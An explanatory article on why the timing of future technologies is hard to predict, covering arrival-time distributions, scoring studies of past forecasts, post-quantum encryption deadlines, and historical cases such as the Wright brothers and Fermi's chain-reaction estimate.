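# Why the timing of future technologies is hard to predict, and how hopes differ from forecasts

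## What are dated technology predictions, hopes and forecasts?

A dated technology prediction says that a technology will exist, or reach a stated level of performance, by or around a given time, such as "Fusion plants will supply the grid by 2045." People who make such predictions are often right that the technology is possible but wrong about the date by decades, in either direction. Other remarks mention or imply a date without predicting anything. A physicist who says she hopes to see a fusion plant in her lifetime is saying that she wants one and thinks it possible, but not how likely she thinks it is. A journalist may still report her hope as a forecast.

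Technology forecasting as an organised discipline grew out of military planning. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* (US National Academies, 2009) treats 1945 as the turning point, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed wartime technology for the Army Air Forces and suggested directions for future research. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force from the late 1940s, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Companies took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s. Such a forecast may concern a technology's invention, timing, performance or rate of spread, and a forecaster who is right about performance can still be badly wrong about timing.

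### Possible, built, and when

The prediction about fusion plants answers three questions at once: whether such a plant is possible, whether anyone will build one, and when.

Scientists can sometimes establish early whether a technology is possible, because that depends on physics and engineering principles. Whether anyone will build it and keep building it depends on money, law and what people turn out to want. Helicopters have worked for generations, but hardly anyone commutes in one. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko uses that example in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, where he calls the human factor the main difficulty in technology prediction. He adds that people also underestimate technologies, and that the success of mobile phones surprised even some of their inventors. He also cites the railway, which both supporters and opponents expected to replace horses. The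 number of horses in Britain did not peak until 1905, because they were needed to cart goods to the station.

The probability that a technology arrives by some date cannot exceed the probability that anyone ever builds it, which cannot exceed the probability that it is possible at all. Someone who is 95% sure that a machine is possible, and 80% sure that people will eventually build it if it is, can assign at most a 76% chance to its arrival by any given date. A demonstration of the principle might raise their confidence that it is possible to 100%, and so raise the maximum to 80%, but it would not show whether the machine will arrive in ten years or in sixty.

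### What counts as arrival

A date for a future technology is meaningful only if the speaker specifies a milestone, the observable event that counts as the technology's arrival. Physicists established the photovoltaic effect, by which light produces an electric current, in the late 1870s. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The first commercial solar units on the German grid date from 1991, and solar power came into widespread use there in 2009. Someone who predicted in 1950 that solar electricity would arrive by 1960 would have been right if they meant a working cell, 31 years too early if they meant commercial units on the German grid, and 49 years too early if they meant widespread use there.

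Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, collected those dates along with the dates of twelve other technologies. The median time from invention to widespread use was 32 years, ranging from 20 for the flat-screen LCD television to 69 for the car. They found no agreed definition of "widespread", so they used the year in which the number in use first reached a fifth of its peak. By that rule, the car became common in the United States only in 1954, when Americans already had 53 million of them, because the number kept growing and reached 258 million by 2014. The result surprised the researchers. They also chose only technologies that succeeded, so their median is a poor guide to an invention that may still fail.

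Some milestones are vaguely defined. Forecasters define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, in different ways. For that reason, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, told readers to be wary of their own pooled figures. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it from a distance and plan for it, but once they are in the mist they cannot agree on where they entered it. A vague milestone can still be useful for planning well ahead, but it is too imprecise to settle a bet about when it was reached.

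### One forecast, several dates

Suppose that in 2026 an engineer forecasts when somebody will reach a clear milestone with a new machine. She gives a 10% chance by 2029, a 50% chance by 2036 and a 90% chance by 2060. These figures are three points on an arrival-time distribution, which gives the probability that the technology will have reached the milestone by each future date. Later sections reuse this example.

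Her median date is 2036, which means she thinks the machine is 50% likely to arrive by then. The horizon of a prediction is the time between when it is made and the date it names, so the horizon of her median date is ten years. Her most likely year, which statisticians call the mode, is the single year to which she gives the highest probability. Three points do not determine that year, but a lognormal curve, a standard lopsided curve for quantities that cannot fall below zero, passes almost exactly through all three and peaks around 2030. On that curve, she gives about one chance in fifteen to 2030, more than to almost any other year, but still thinks it 83% likely that the machine will not have arrived by the end of 2030.

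| Date | Chance of arrival by then | Horizon from 2026 | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | 3 years | early end of her 80% range |
| about 2030 | about 17% | about 4 years | most likely year |
| 2036 | 50% | 10 years | median date |
| 2060 | 90% | 34 years | late end of her 80% range |

The range extends seven years before the median and twenty-four years after it, partly because the machine cannot arrive before today but could arrive arbitrarily late. The rest of the asymmetry comes from uncertainty about the pace of work. If work goes about three times as fast as the engineer expects, a ten-year wait shrinks to roughly three years, but if it goes about three times as slowly, the wait stretches past thirty. So even if she is equally unsure about the pace in both directions, the date is much more uncertain on the late side. The last 10% of her probability covers every year after 2060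 as well as the chance that nobody ever builds the machine.

Forecasters seldom quote an average date because of that chance of "never". The short note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) explains that the average becomes infinite or undefined if the forecaster gives any probability to the technology never arriving. The median is still defined as long as the forecaster thinks the technology is more likely than not to arrive eventually. The note's author wrote it after being confused about what people mean in conversation by "a two-year timeline", since they rarely say which number they have in mind.

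Real forecasts have this shape too. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, published a probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord's Forethought essay, the distribution peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, the 10th percentile is 2027, and the 90th is after 2050. Ord remarks that academics may want a named year read as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the technology hasn't arrived.

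Newspapers have already confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, in April 2025, and later released a new forecasting model. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers then compared the group's old most likely year with output from the new model that was much closer to a median. Only a comparison of one median with another could show how far Kokotajlo's forecast had moved. His median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

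### Kinds of statement about dates

Few people who talk about dates give a probability distribution. Instead, they make several kinds of statements, which are easiest to tell apart when they concern the same machine, so the examples here are all about a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption in common use.

- A *hope* is a wish for an outcome the speaker thinks possible: "I hope to see one before I retire."
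- A *goal* is a date that someone intends to meet and works towards, such as the 2029 date in Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* for the move to encryption that would withstand the machine.
- A *live possibility* is an outcome the speaker is not confident will fail to happen: "There might be one by 2035."
- A *surprise statement* sets a rough bound on a probability: "I would be surprised if one existed by 2029."
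- A *conditional forecast* holds only under a stated condition: "If the funding doubles, we will have one by 2033."
- In a *forecast with probabilities* the speaker attaches numbers to dates, as did the 26 experts in the survey by Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, who put the chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.
- A *categorical forecast* is a firm claim with no stated doubt: "Nobody will have one before 2040."

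The US government describes this machine as a live possibility. In July 2024 the White House budget office (OMB) wrote in its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* that steady progress "may yield" such a computer "in the coming decade". Two years later the office's director repeated the words in a memorandum, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). The end of the coming decade had moved from 2034 to 2036, but neither statement was wrong, because "may" is compatible with any outcome. The survey's percentages, however, can be tested against what happens.

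Forecasts like these can be tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events happen. If the engineer were well calibrated and made the same forecast for a hundred unrelated machines, about ten should arrive by 2029, fifty by 2036 and ninety by 2060. A single machine arriving in 2029 would not prove her wrong, because she gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knew only that a tenth of all such projects finish within three years could give every project a 10% chance and be perfectly calibrated, with no idea which ones were promising.

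### Who relies on dates

Funders have to judge whether research will produce results in time. Gross and colleagues, who had climate policy in mind, found that the four ways of generating electricity they studied took a median of 43 years to go from invention to widespread use. A government that counts on an undiscovered technology to cut emissions by mid-century may therefore wait too long and neglect technologies it could already deploy. Early progress is slow as well. Analysts at the International Energy Agency found that only 3% of the energy technologies they track had moved up two steps of maturity in five years. Funders can also make the opposite mistake, which is harder to notice. If they withhold money because they believe a technology is remote, it arrives later than it could have, and the delay seems to confirm their belief.

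An army that expects a weapon too early spends money on equipment that does not work yet, while one that expects it too late may first encounter it when an enemy uses it.

Investors who are early can run out of money before customers appear, and those who are late lose the market. The National Academies' examples of lost markets include IBM, which ultimately lost the personal computer business; AT&T, which never controlled mobile phones or the internet despite its early dominance; and Xerox, which failed to profit from its own pioneering work on graphical screens. Early forecasters of these technologies had not imagined how falling prices and growing networks of users would reinforce each other.

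The people responsible for replacing today's encryption have to act before they know whether or when a code-breaking quantum computer will be built. Such a computer would break much of that encryption, and replacing it takes years. In 2024 OMB published a rough estimate that the replacement would cost $7.1 billion for priority federal systems between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. Waiting is risky because an adversary can copy encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists. A file copied in 2026 that must stay secret for fifteen years needs protection against any such computer built before 2041.

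Washington has therefore brought its dates forward. The earlier aim was to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. In June 2026, President Trump's order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) gave agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to change how they sign documents digitally. These dates are goals for the replacement work, not forecasts of when the computer will arrive. Coker (2026) reported in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that federal standards officials were still issuing guidance in October on how to meet them. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, said in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* that 2031 was "too late. Way too late."

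If she is wrong and the machine takes until 2060, agencies will have spent the money decades sooner than they had to. If she is right, new encryption will protect whatever they send after adopting it, but not files an adversary has already copied.

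## How accurate have dated predictions been?

Researchers who scored old technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from how they defined success. Some counted a forecast as correct if the technology arrived close to the predicted year, others if it existed by that year. The evidence is also thin. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found that most studies of technology forecasts cover horizons of three to five years and hardly any go beyond twenty.

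### Arrival near the named year

The lowest figure comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a study for the US Department of Defense that checked whether and when each predicted event had happened. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon (the time from the forecast to the named year) on either side of that year, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that about 38–39% of the study's forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons.

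Fye and colleagues compared nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, but forecasts collected from experts included the largest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. They also found that forecasters named dates too late as often as too early. If that held in general, adding a few years to forecasts would not make them more accurate.

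*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a later follow-up by one of the same four researchers, covered only long horizons. It collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, the oldest from 1964, and established what had happened in 435 cases. Of these, 128 concerned technology and the rest population, the economy and other subjects. Under the same 30% rule, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded. For all subjects together, the success rate barely changed with the horizon: 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond twenty.

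The same consultancy applied the same rule here and got more than twice the success rate, so 14% is probably too low to serve as a general figure for long-range technology forecasts. The comparison is imperfect, because the two samples differ and Fye and colleagues had excluded horizons above twenty years as outliers. The 30% rule also allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine, so a similar success rate across horizons does not mean that distant dates are as easy to predict as near ones.

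Mullins also found that early and late errors balanced, but she could measure an error only when the event had happened. Of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, 152 were for events that happened within the allowed window, 84 were for events that happened outside it, and 187 were for events that had not happened. Many of those 187 forecasts were too early or simply wrong, but the average error excludes all of them.

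The expert forecasts that Mullins collected show how misleading that average can be. The 19 that came true did so about six years sooner than predicted, on average, which makes the experts look too cautious, but this figure leaves out another 39 that had not come true. Only a third of the expert forecasts came true, against two-thirds of those based on quantitative trends, so this sample does not support the earlier conclusion that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND study, which is not enough to settle the question.

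### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technologists and futurists to rate every item. The ratings, from best to worst, were "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the items had an average rating of "Okay" or better, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

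The judges gave some of their best marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business computers and satellite broadcasts straight to the home. They gave some of their worst to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were correct in computers and communication, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper.

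Kahn and Wiener had been very sure of their list. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of those estimates. Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the hundred to come true. As support, he cites another list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener put at odds between one to five and five to one. Those odds are probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list more than 83% likely. If Muehlhauser is right, they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

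In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run Open Philanthropy at the time, argues that people can be badly overconfident and still make interesting predictions with a fair chance of coming true. He commissioned a scoring of predictions that three science fiction writers had made in their non-fiction, all looking at least thirty years ahead. Leaving out the ambiguous cases, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. The exercise shows little about timing, because most of the predictions had no clear date and the scorers filled in a time horizon typical of the author.

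Karnofsky also cites a better test of how a forecast's horizon affects its accuracy, because it compares predictions one person made in the same year. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for both 2009 and 2019. His predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false, but among those for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

### Existence by the named year

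Kott and Perconti, both senior managers at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more favourable result. They collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). They could skip subjects outside their expertise, but every prediction got at least four assessments.

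Kott and Perconti gave a technology full marks if, by the end of 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built a complete system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. They chose this milestone because armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon in quantity, so counting weapons in service would have measured politics as well as technology.

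The average mark was 0.76. The 38 statements about information technologies, such as palm-sized drones that send pictures to front-line troops, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times, or about once in 30 if half-right statements count as wrong.

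A perfect score was impossible because some of the statements contradicted each other. In the novel, an aircraft carried an electromagnetic gun, while the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon predicted in a book that no ground or air platform would have one. Kott and Perconti also published two years before the target date, so the assessors may have marked down predictions of technology that arrived in 2019.

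Kott and Perconti cited another thirty-year forecast as support. In 1981 researchers drew up 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked the predictions in 2011 and found that 13 of the 18 (72%) were right. This is weak evidence, since someone tossing a coin for each scenario would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty. It can also be easy to predict that a far-fetched scenario will not happen.

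Kott and Perconti (2025) repeated the military figure for NATO readers. They wrote in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* that accuracy was "76% or better", and that forecasts this good could guide decisions about military research.

### How 14% and 76% can both be right

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the technology arrived near the named year. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon in either direction, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would be correct if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed by the named year, however early it arrived.

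| Technology | Actual arrival | Window rule (2014–2026) | Deadline rule (by 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2004 | wrong | right |
| B | 2009 | wrong | right |
| C | 2012 | wrong | right |
| D | 2018 | right | right |
| E | 2024 | right | wrong |
| **Score** | | **40%** | **80%** |

The laboratory's forecasts are 40% accurate under one rule and 80% under the other. Technology A came sixteen years early and still counts as a success under the deadline rule. That is reasonable for an army that only wants to know what it will be able to buy in 2020, but the deadline rule would be a poor way to score forecasts of a code-breaking quantum computer. If an agency believed in 2026 that the machine would arrive in 2040, and it arrived in 2028, the forecast would count as a success even though the agency's secrets would be exposed. Forecasters can also improve their scores under the deadline rule by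 naming later dates, which doesn't help under the window rule if the technology comes early.

The choice of rule probably does not explain the whole gap. Mullins recorded whether each event had happened at all, as well as whether it happened in the window, which allows a rough check. Ignoring dates raises the success rate in her data from 36% to 56%, still well short of 76%.

Some of the remaining difference may come from what counts as a technology's arrival. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived once a tested system existed anywhere in the developed world. By that standard, solar power would probably have arrived with the first practical cell, decades before it was widely used. The choice of forecasts also matters, because a list with many easy predictions will score well under any rule.

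### What the scores leave out

Kott and Perconti explain that the military writers often qualified their predictions with phrases such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made in research Z". Kott and Perconti deleted these qualifiers and scored the flat claim that the technology would be available by 2020. In the previous section's terms, they turned live possibilities and conditional forecasts into categorical ones.

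Deleting expressions of uncertainty could distort a writer's record in either direction. A writer who had called a technology possible got full credit if it arrived and a zero if it did not. O'Hanlon, who supplied the most statements, had discussed his uncertainty at length, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge they had to ignore. The 0.76 therefore measures how often the technologies these writers described came to exist. It does not measure how well calibrated the writers were, because nobody recorded how likely they thought each technology was.

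Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived but that nobody on their list had predicted. They call this omission perhaps a far more serious limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts, since an unforeseen weapon can do as much harm as a wrongly predicted one. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) describes surprise as a recurring feature of science and defence.

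Two studies of civilian technology did count omissions. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Four of them had annual sales above $10 billion, but so did eight technologies that the magazine had not picked, three of which had passed $100 billion. Sales are a demanding test for recent inventions, but most of the biggest markets were missing from the list. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) found fewer omissions when it reviewed experts' 2001 predictions about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. Clinicians judged 15 of the 17 predictions close to correct or right in direction, and named three breakthroughs that the experts had not predicted.

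Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, is the most thorough sceptic about these scores. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he wanted to know how far a grant-maker could trust forecasts ten or more years ahead. He gave seven reasons for concluding that he could learn little from past forecasting exercises.

Many dated forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for instance, RAND's experts predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". They also expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka, which fits that description, had been in use since 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading the prediction. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A forecaster in 1967 gave a figure for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that Mullins's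 team found disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15.

Muehlhauser's third reason is that forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. The fourth is the lack of a baseline. An average of 0.76 would be more impressive if well-informed people in the 1990s had disagreed about most of the 81 statements, but at least one, that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, was probably uncontroversial. Mullins did calculate a baseline. She estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method did better. But the expert forecasts in her analysis succeeded only 17% of the time. Her statistical test showed that this was not significantly worse than guessing, which does not mean it was better. Muehlhauser is also not convinced by the 21% estimate.

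His remaining reasons would limit what anyone could learn from the scores even if the scores were sound. The forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since there was usually no concrete plan to check their answers. The studies were not experiments, so they don't establish why one group of forecasts did better than another. In Mullins's data, for example, it is hard to separate the effect of the expert method from the effect of that one RAND study. The forecasts a grant-maker needs may also be quite unlike the ones researchers have scored.

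Muehlhauser also found that the window rule produced some strange results. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. Mullins treated it as a prediction of when the stations would first have those antennas, and marked it as thirteen years off because they already had them in 1972. Other forecasts didn't predict that a technology would arrive, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Muehlhauser, who paid for the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

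### Direction, date and trend

Muehlhauser's objections weaken the headline percentages most. Those percentages depend on how hard the forecasts were and how generously graders scored them. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because the same people applied the same rule to every forecast. Two patterns appear in these comparisons.

Forecasters predict the direction of technology better than the dates. Of the 236 events in Mullins's analysis that occurred, more than a third fell outside the window. Kott and Perconti found that 66 of their 81 statements, or 81%, were at least half true by their deadline. When they asked whether a statement pointed to a field with significant advances and continuing investment, the number rose to 72, or 89%. That is the highest success rate in any of these studies, but the test is also the easiest to pass, because a field can make progress and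 attract money for decades without producing the predicted machine.

Forecasters also do better with steady trends than with new kinds of physical system. Albright found that forecasts about computing were far more accurate than those about other fields, and Kott and Perconti found the same for information technologies. Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why. In Mullins's sample, 48% of the forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from experts. But trend-based forecasts can also fail, and while NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 68% right, only 20% were right in a set from the UN's food agency.

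A steady trend in the performance of one kind of machine does not help much in predicting when a different kind will be ready. A chart in War on the Rocks shows the performance of direct-fire weapons, which shoot at targets in plain view, rising steadily over 700 years. Yet in Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about weapons for visible targets were the least accurate of any category, at 0.50. Few of those forecasts were about better versions of existing guns, and several were about lasers and electromagnetic guns, which work on different principles.

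## Why can a technology look decades away shortly before it arrives?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters named dates too late about as often as too early. The best-known account of the late errors is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He argues that a technology can look as remote two years before it arrives as it did fifty years before. His historical evidence comes mainly from powered flight and nuclear fission, and some of it is weaker than it first appears. Many of the early errors came from people who backed good ideas before anyone could make them work.

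### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thinks that when people say a technology is fifty years away, they often mean only that they don't see how to build it. Someone can be in that position fifty years before a breakthrough, two years before it, or even afterwards if they haven't heard the news, and it feels the same each time. Some people who say "fifty years" turn out to be right, but they would have said the same thing if the breakthrough had been close. To know that it was decades away, they would need to know which pieces were missing and how hard each one was to get, and people seldom know that until the problem is nearly solved.

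Most people who comment on a technology also know less than the people closest to building it. A technology arrives when the best-informed team can make it work, so average knowledge of the field is poor evidence about the date. Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago in 1942. Three months before it ran, Fermi could see how to do it, but Yudkowsky supposes that a physicist outside the project would still have thought it was fifty years away.

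Specialists can also go wrong by estimating the remaining work from how hard today's tools are to use. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it took before one computer science graduate could do in a week anything that the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. But researchers never feel the work getting easier, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy, so they will get no warning if they wait for their own jobs to stop feeling difficult.

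A technology's arrival looks easier to predict in hindsight because someone who knows the outcome can pick out the signs that mattered. People at the time saw those signs mixed up with many others that led nowhere.

The "fire alarm" in the title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. By Yudkowsky's account, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. He thinks the students with the actors were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too. He predicts that AGI will have no equivalent, since people will be able to argue about what every early sign means.

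He concludes that people can rarely predict timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead. That counts against confident early dates as much as late ones, because not knowing how to build something is no evidence that it is near. He suspects that the best forecasters would have said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" on both occasions.

The strength of the argument depends on how often experts say "decades" shortly before a technology arrives. Suppose a listener gives a machine a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and an expert then says it is decades away. If experts say this 90% of the time when the machine is more than five years off, and 80% of the time when it is closer, the listener should lower the 10% only to 9%. If they say it just 20% of the time when the machine is close, the listener should lower it to about 2%. Yudkowsky says that key technologies have "very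 often" seemed decades away five years before they appeared, which would put the true figure near 80%, but his evidence is a few famous stories.

### What Wilbur Wright said

In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Wilbur recounted this in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a medal from the Aéro-Club de France, according to Aviation Quotations. In another account, reproduced in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". The brothers were in their early thirties, so the two versions roughly agree.

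In a third version, the figure is a thousand years. Orville later remembered it that way, and Time magazine and the brothers' biographer Fred Kelly repeated it. Yudkowsky gave the figure as fifty years in his 2017 essay, but as a thousand in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for his later book with Nate Soares.

All these accounts date from after the brothers had flown, and Wilbur was describing a low moment. Their 1901 glider had more than 300 square feet of wing but lifted much less than they had calculated. Although they had broken the distance record for gliding, when they added up the time and money they had spent, they considered the experiments a failure and doubted that they would resume them. Wilbur made the remark privately, in that mood, and without defining "fly", so it was more an expression of discouragement than a considered forecast.

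A few weeks later Wilbur gave engineers in Chicago a much more careful assessment. His lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering. He thought inventors had already solved the first two "to a certain extent", and that solving the third would bring the age of flying machines, because all other difficulties were minor. He gave no date. In the same summer he could think both that flight was one problem away and that he would not live to see it, because one unsolved problem can take two years or fifty.

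The lecture is better evidence for Yudkowsky than the famous remark. Wilbur knew as much about gliding as anyone alive, and he was still wrong about which problems remained unsolved. He told the engineers that men already knew how to build wings, but the brothers' gliders were producing less lift than expected, and the brothers had begun to suspect the published figures that everyone relied on. Sheila O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn* quotes a passage by Kelly in which Orville later explained that he found this encouraging because it meant people needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible.

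In his Paris speech, Wilbur said that the shock of being so wrong had made him stop making predictions, but he had made one earlier that year. On 1 January 1908 he wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*) that he still expected others to need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Twelve days later the French-based aviator Henri Farman won a prize for flying a closed circuit of one kilometre.

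Whether Farman proved Wilbur Wright wrong depends on which milestone counts. An editor's note to Wright's letter of 16 January 1908 compares Farman's flight with what the brothers had done in 1904. By October 1905 they had a machine that could bank, fly figures of eight and stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. Three of Wilbur's French rivals were more clearly wrong in the other direction when they predicted, about two years before his New Year letter, that France would surpass the Wrights within three months.

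The New York Times is often listed among the failed forecasters of flight. On 9 October 1903, sixty-nine days before the Wright brothers flew, it suggested that a working flying machine might take from one million to ten million years. The passage is sarcastic, although the book's website, which reprints it, calls it a confident assertion. The writer worked out how long a bird might need to evolve wings, supposed that mathematicians and mechanics would need longer to build a flying machine, and added that their effort might be better spent elsewhere. The editorial is evidence that its writer thought the work was hopeless, not a real estimate of how long it would take.

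### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Fermi's ten per cent

In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine." Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases particles that split others, so the process sustains itself. Yudkowsky sees Rutherford as a specialist judging by the tools of his time. Physicists in 1933 split atoms by laboriously firing particles at them, and getting useful energy that way must have seemed absurd.

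Rutherford flatly dismissed the prospect of useful power, but neither Ord nor Yudkowsky reports that he named a date, so nobody can say how many years he was off. *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), Michael Aird's forum reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, highlights three qualifications in Ord's own footnote: Rutherford's pessimism annoyed Szilard and spurred him to look for a way to produce such power; there is some debate about when Szilard had his idea and how much of the problem he had solved; and Rutherford may have been insincere, trying to hide what he saw as a potential weapon.

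Aird first argued that Rutherford's failed forecast was less surprising if his dismissal had helped to cause the discovery. A reader objected in the comments on *Failures in technology forecasting* that this makes technology look even harder to predict, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to have that effect. Aird accepted the point.

Fermi's case is better documented. In 1939 he told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was also there, replied that a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia is not remote. Less than four years later, Fermi was running the first reactor.

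Yudkowsky writes in his essay that Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Rabi heard the same estimate as a "ten per cent" chance that it was possible and was alarmed, but a listener who hears "90% sure it's impossible" may stop paying attention. Fermi was also estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, not when anyone would produce one, so his answer only set an upper limit on the chance of any particular date. Aird points out that this may simply have been the one time in ten when the unlikely outcome occurs, and that only a larger and fairer sample of Fermi's predictions could show whether he was well calibrated.

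Another reader replied that Fermi's 10% still supports Yudkowsky. Fermi knew as much about the subject as almost anyone, but in 1939 he still lacked most of the information he needed to tell whether a chain reaction would work. The reader added that an expert who says "remote" and means 10% misleads the public about as badly as one who is wrong. Aird answered that people can ask for a number, as they did with Fermi. That helps only if someone asks and the expert is willing to answer.

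Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power, if it was possible at all, was fifty years off. That would be a real forecast of timing, and a badly wrong one, but Yudkowsky admits he has lost the reference. Szilard is a safer example. He was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly, and in 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. As Yudkowsky and Soares's website points out, he could not have added that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

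### How much the famous cases prove

Aird agrees with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude, but his most serious objection is to how they found their examples. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all draw on the same small set of stories. They were probably looking for failed predictions, or remembered the ones that suited their argument. Anyone searching the history of technology could find four embarrassing mistakes, whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The cases therefore show that confident experts can be badly wrong, but they are almost no evidence of how often this happens. Aird adds, more tentatively, that people may keep using the same murky examples because clear ones are hard to find.

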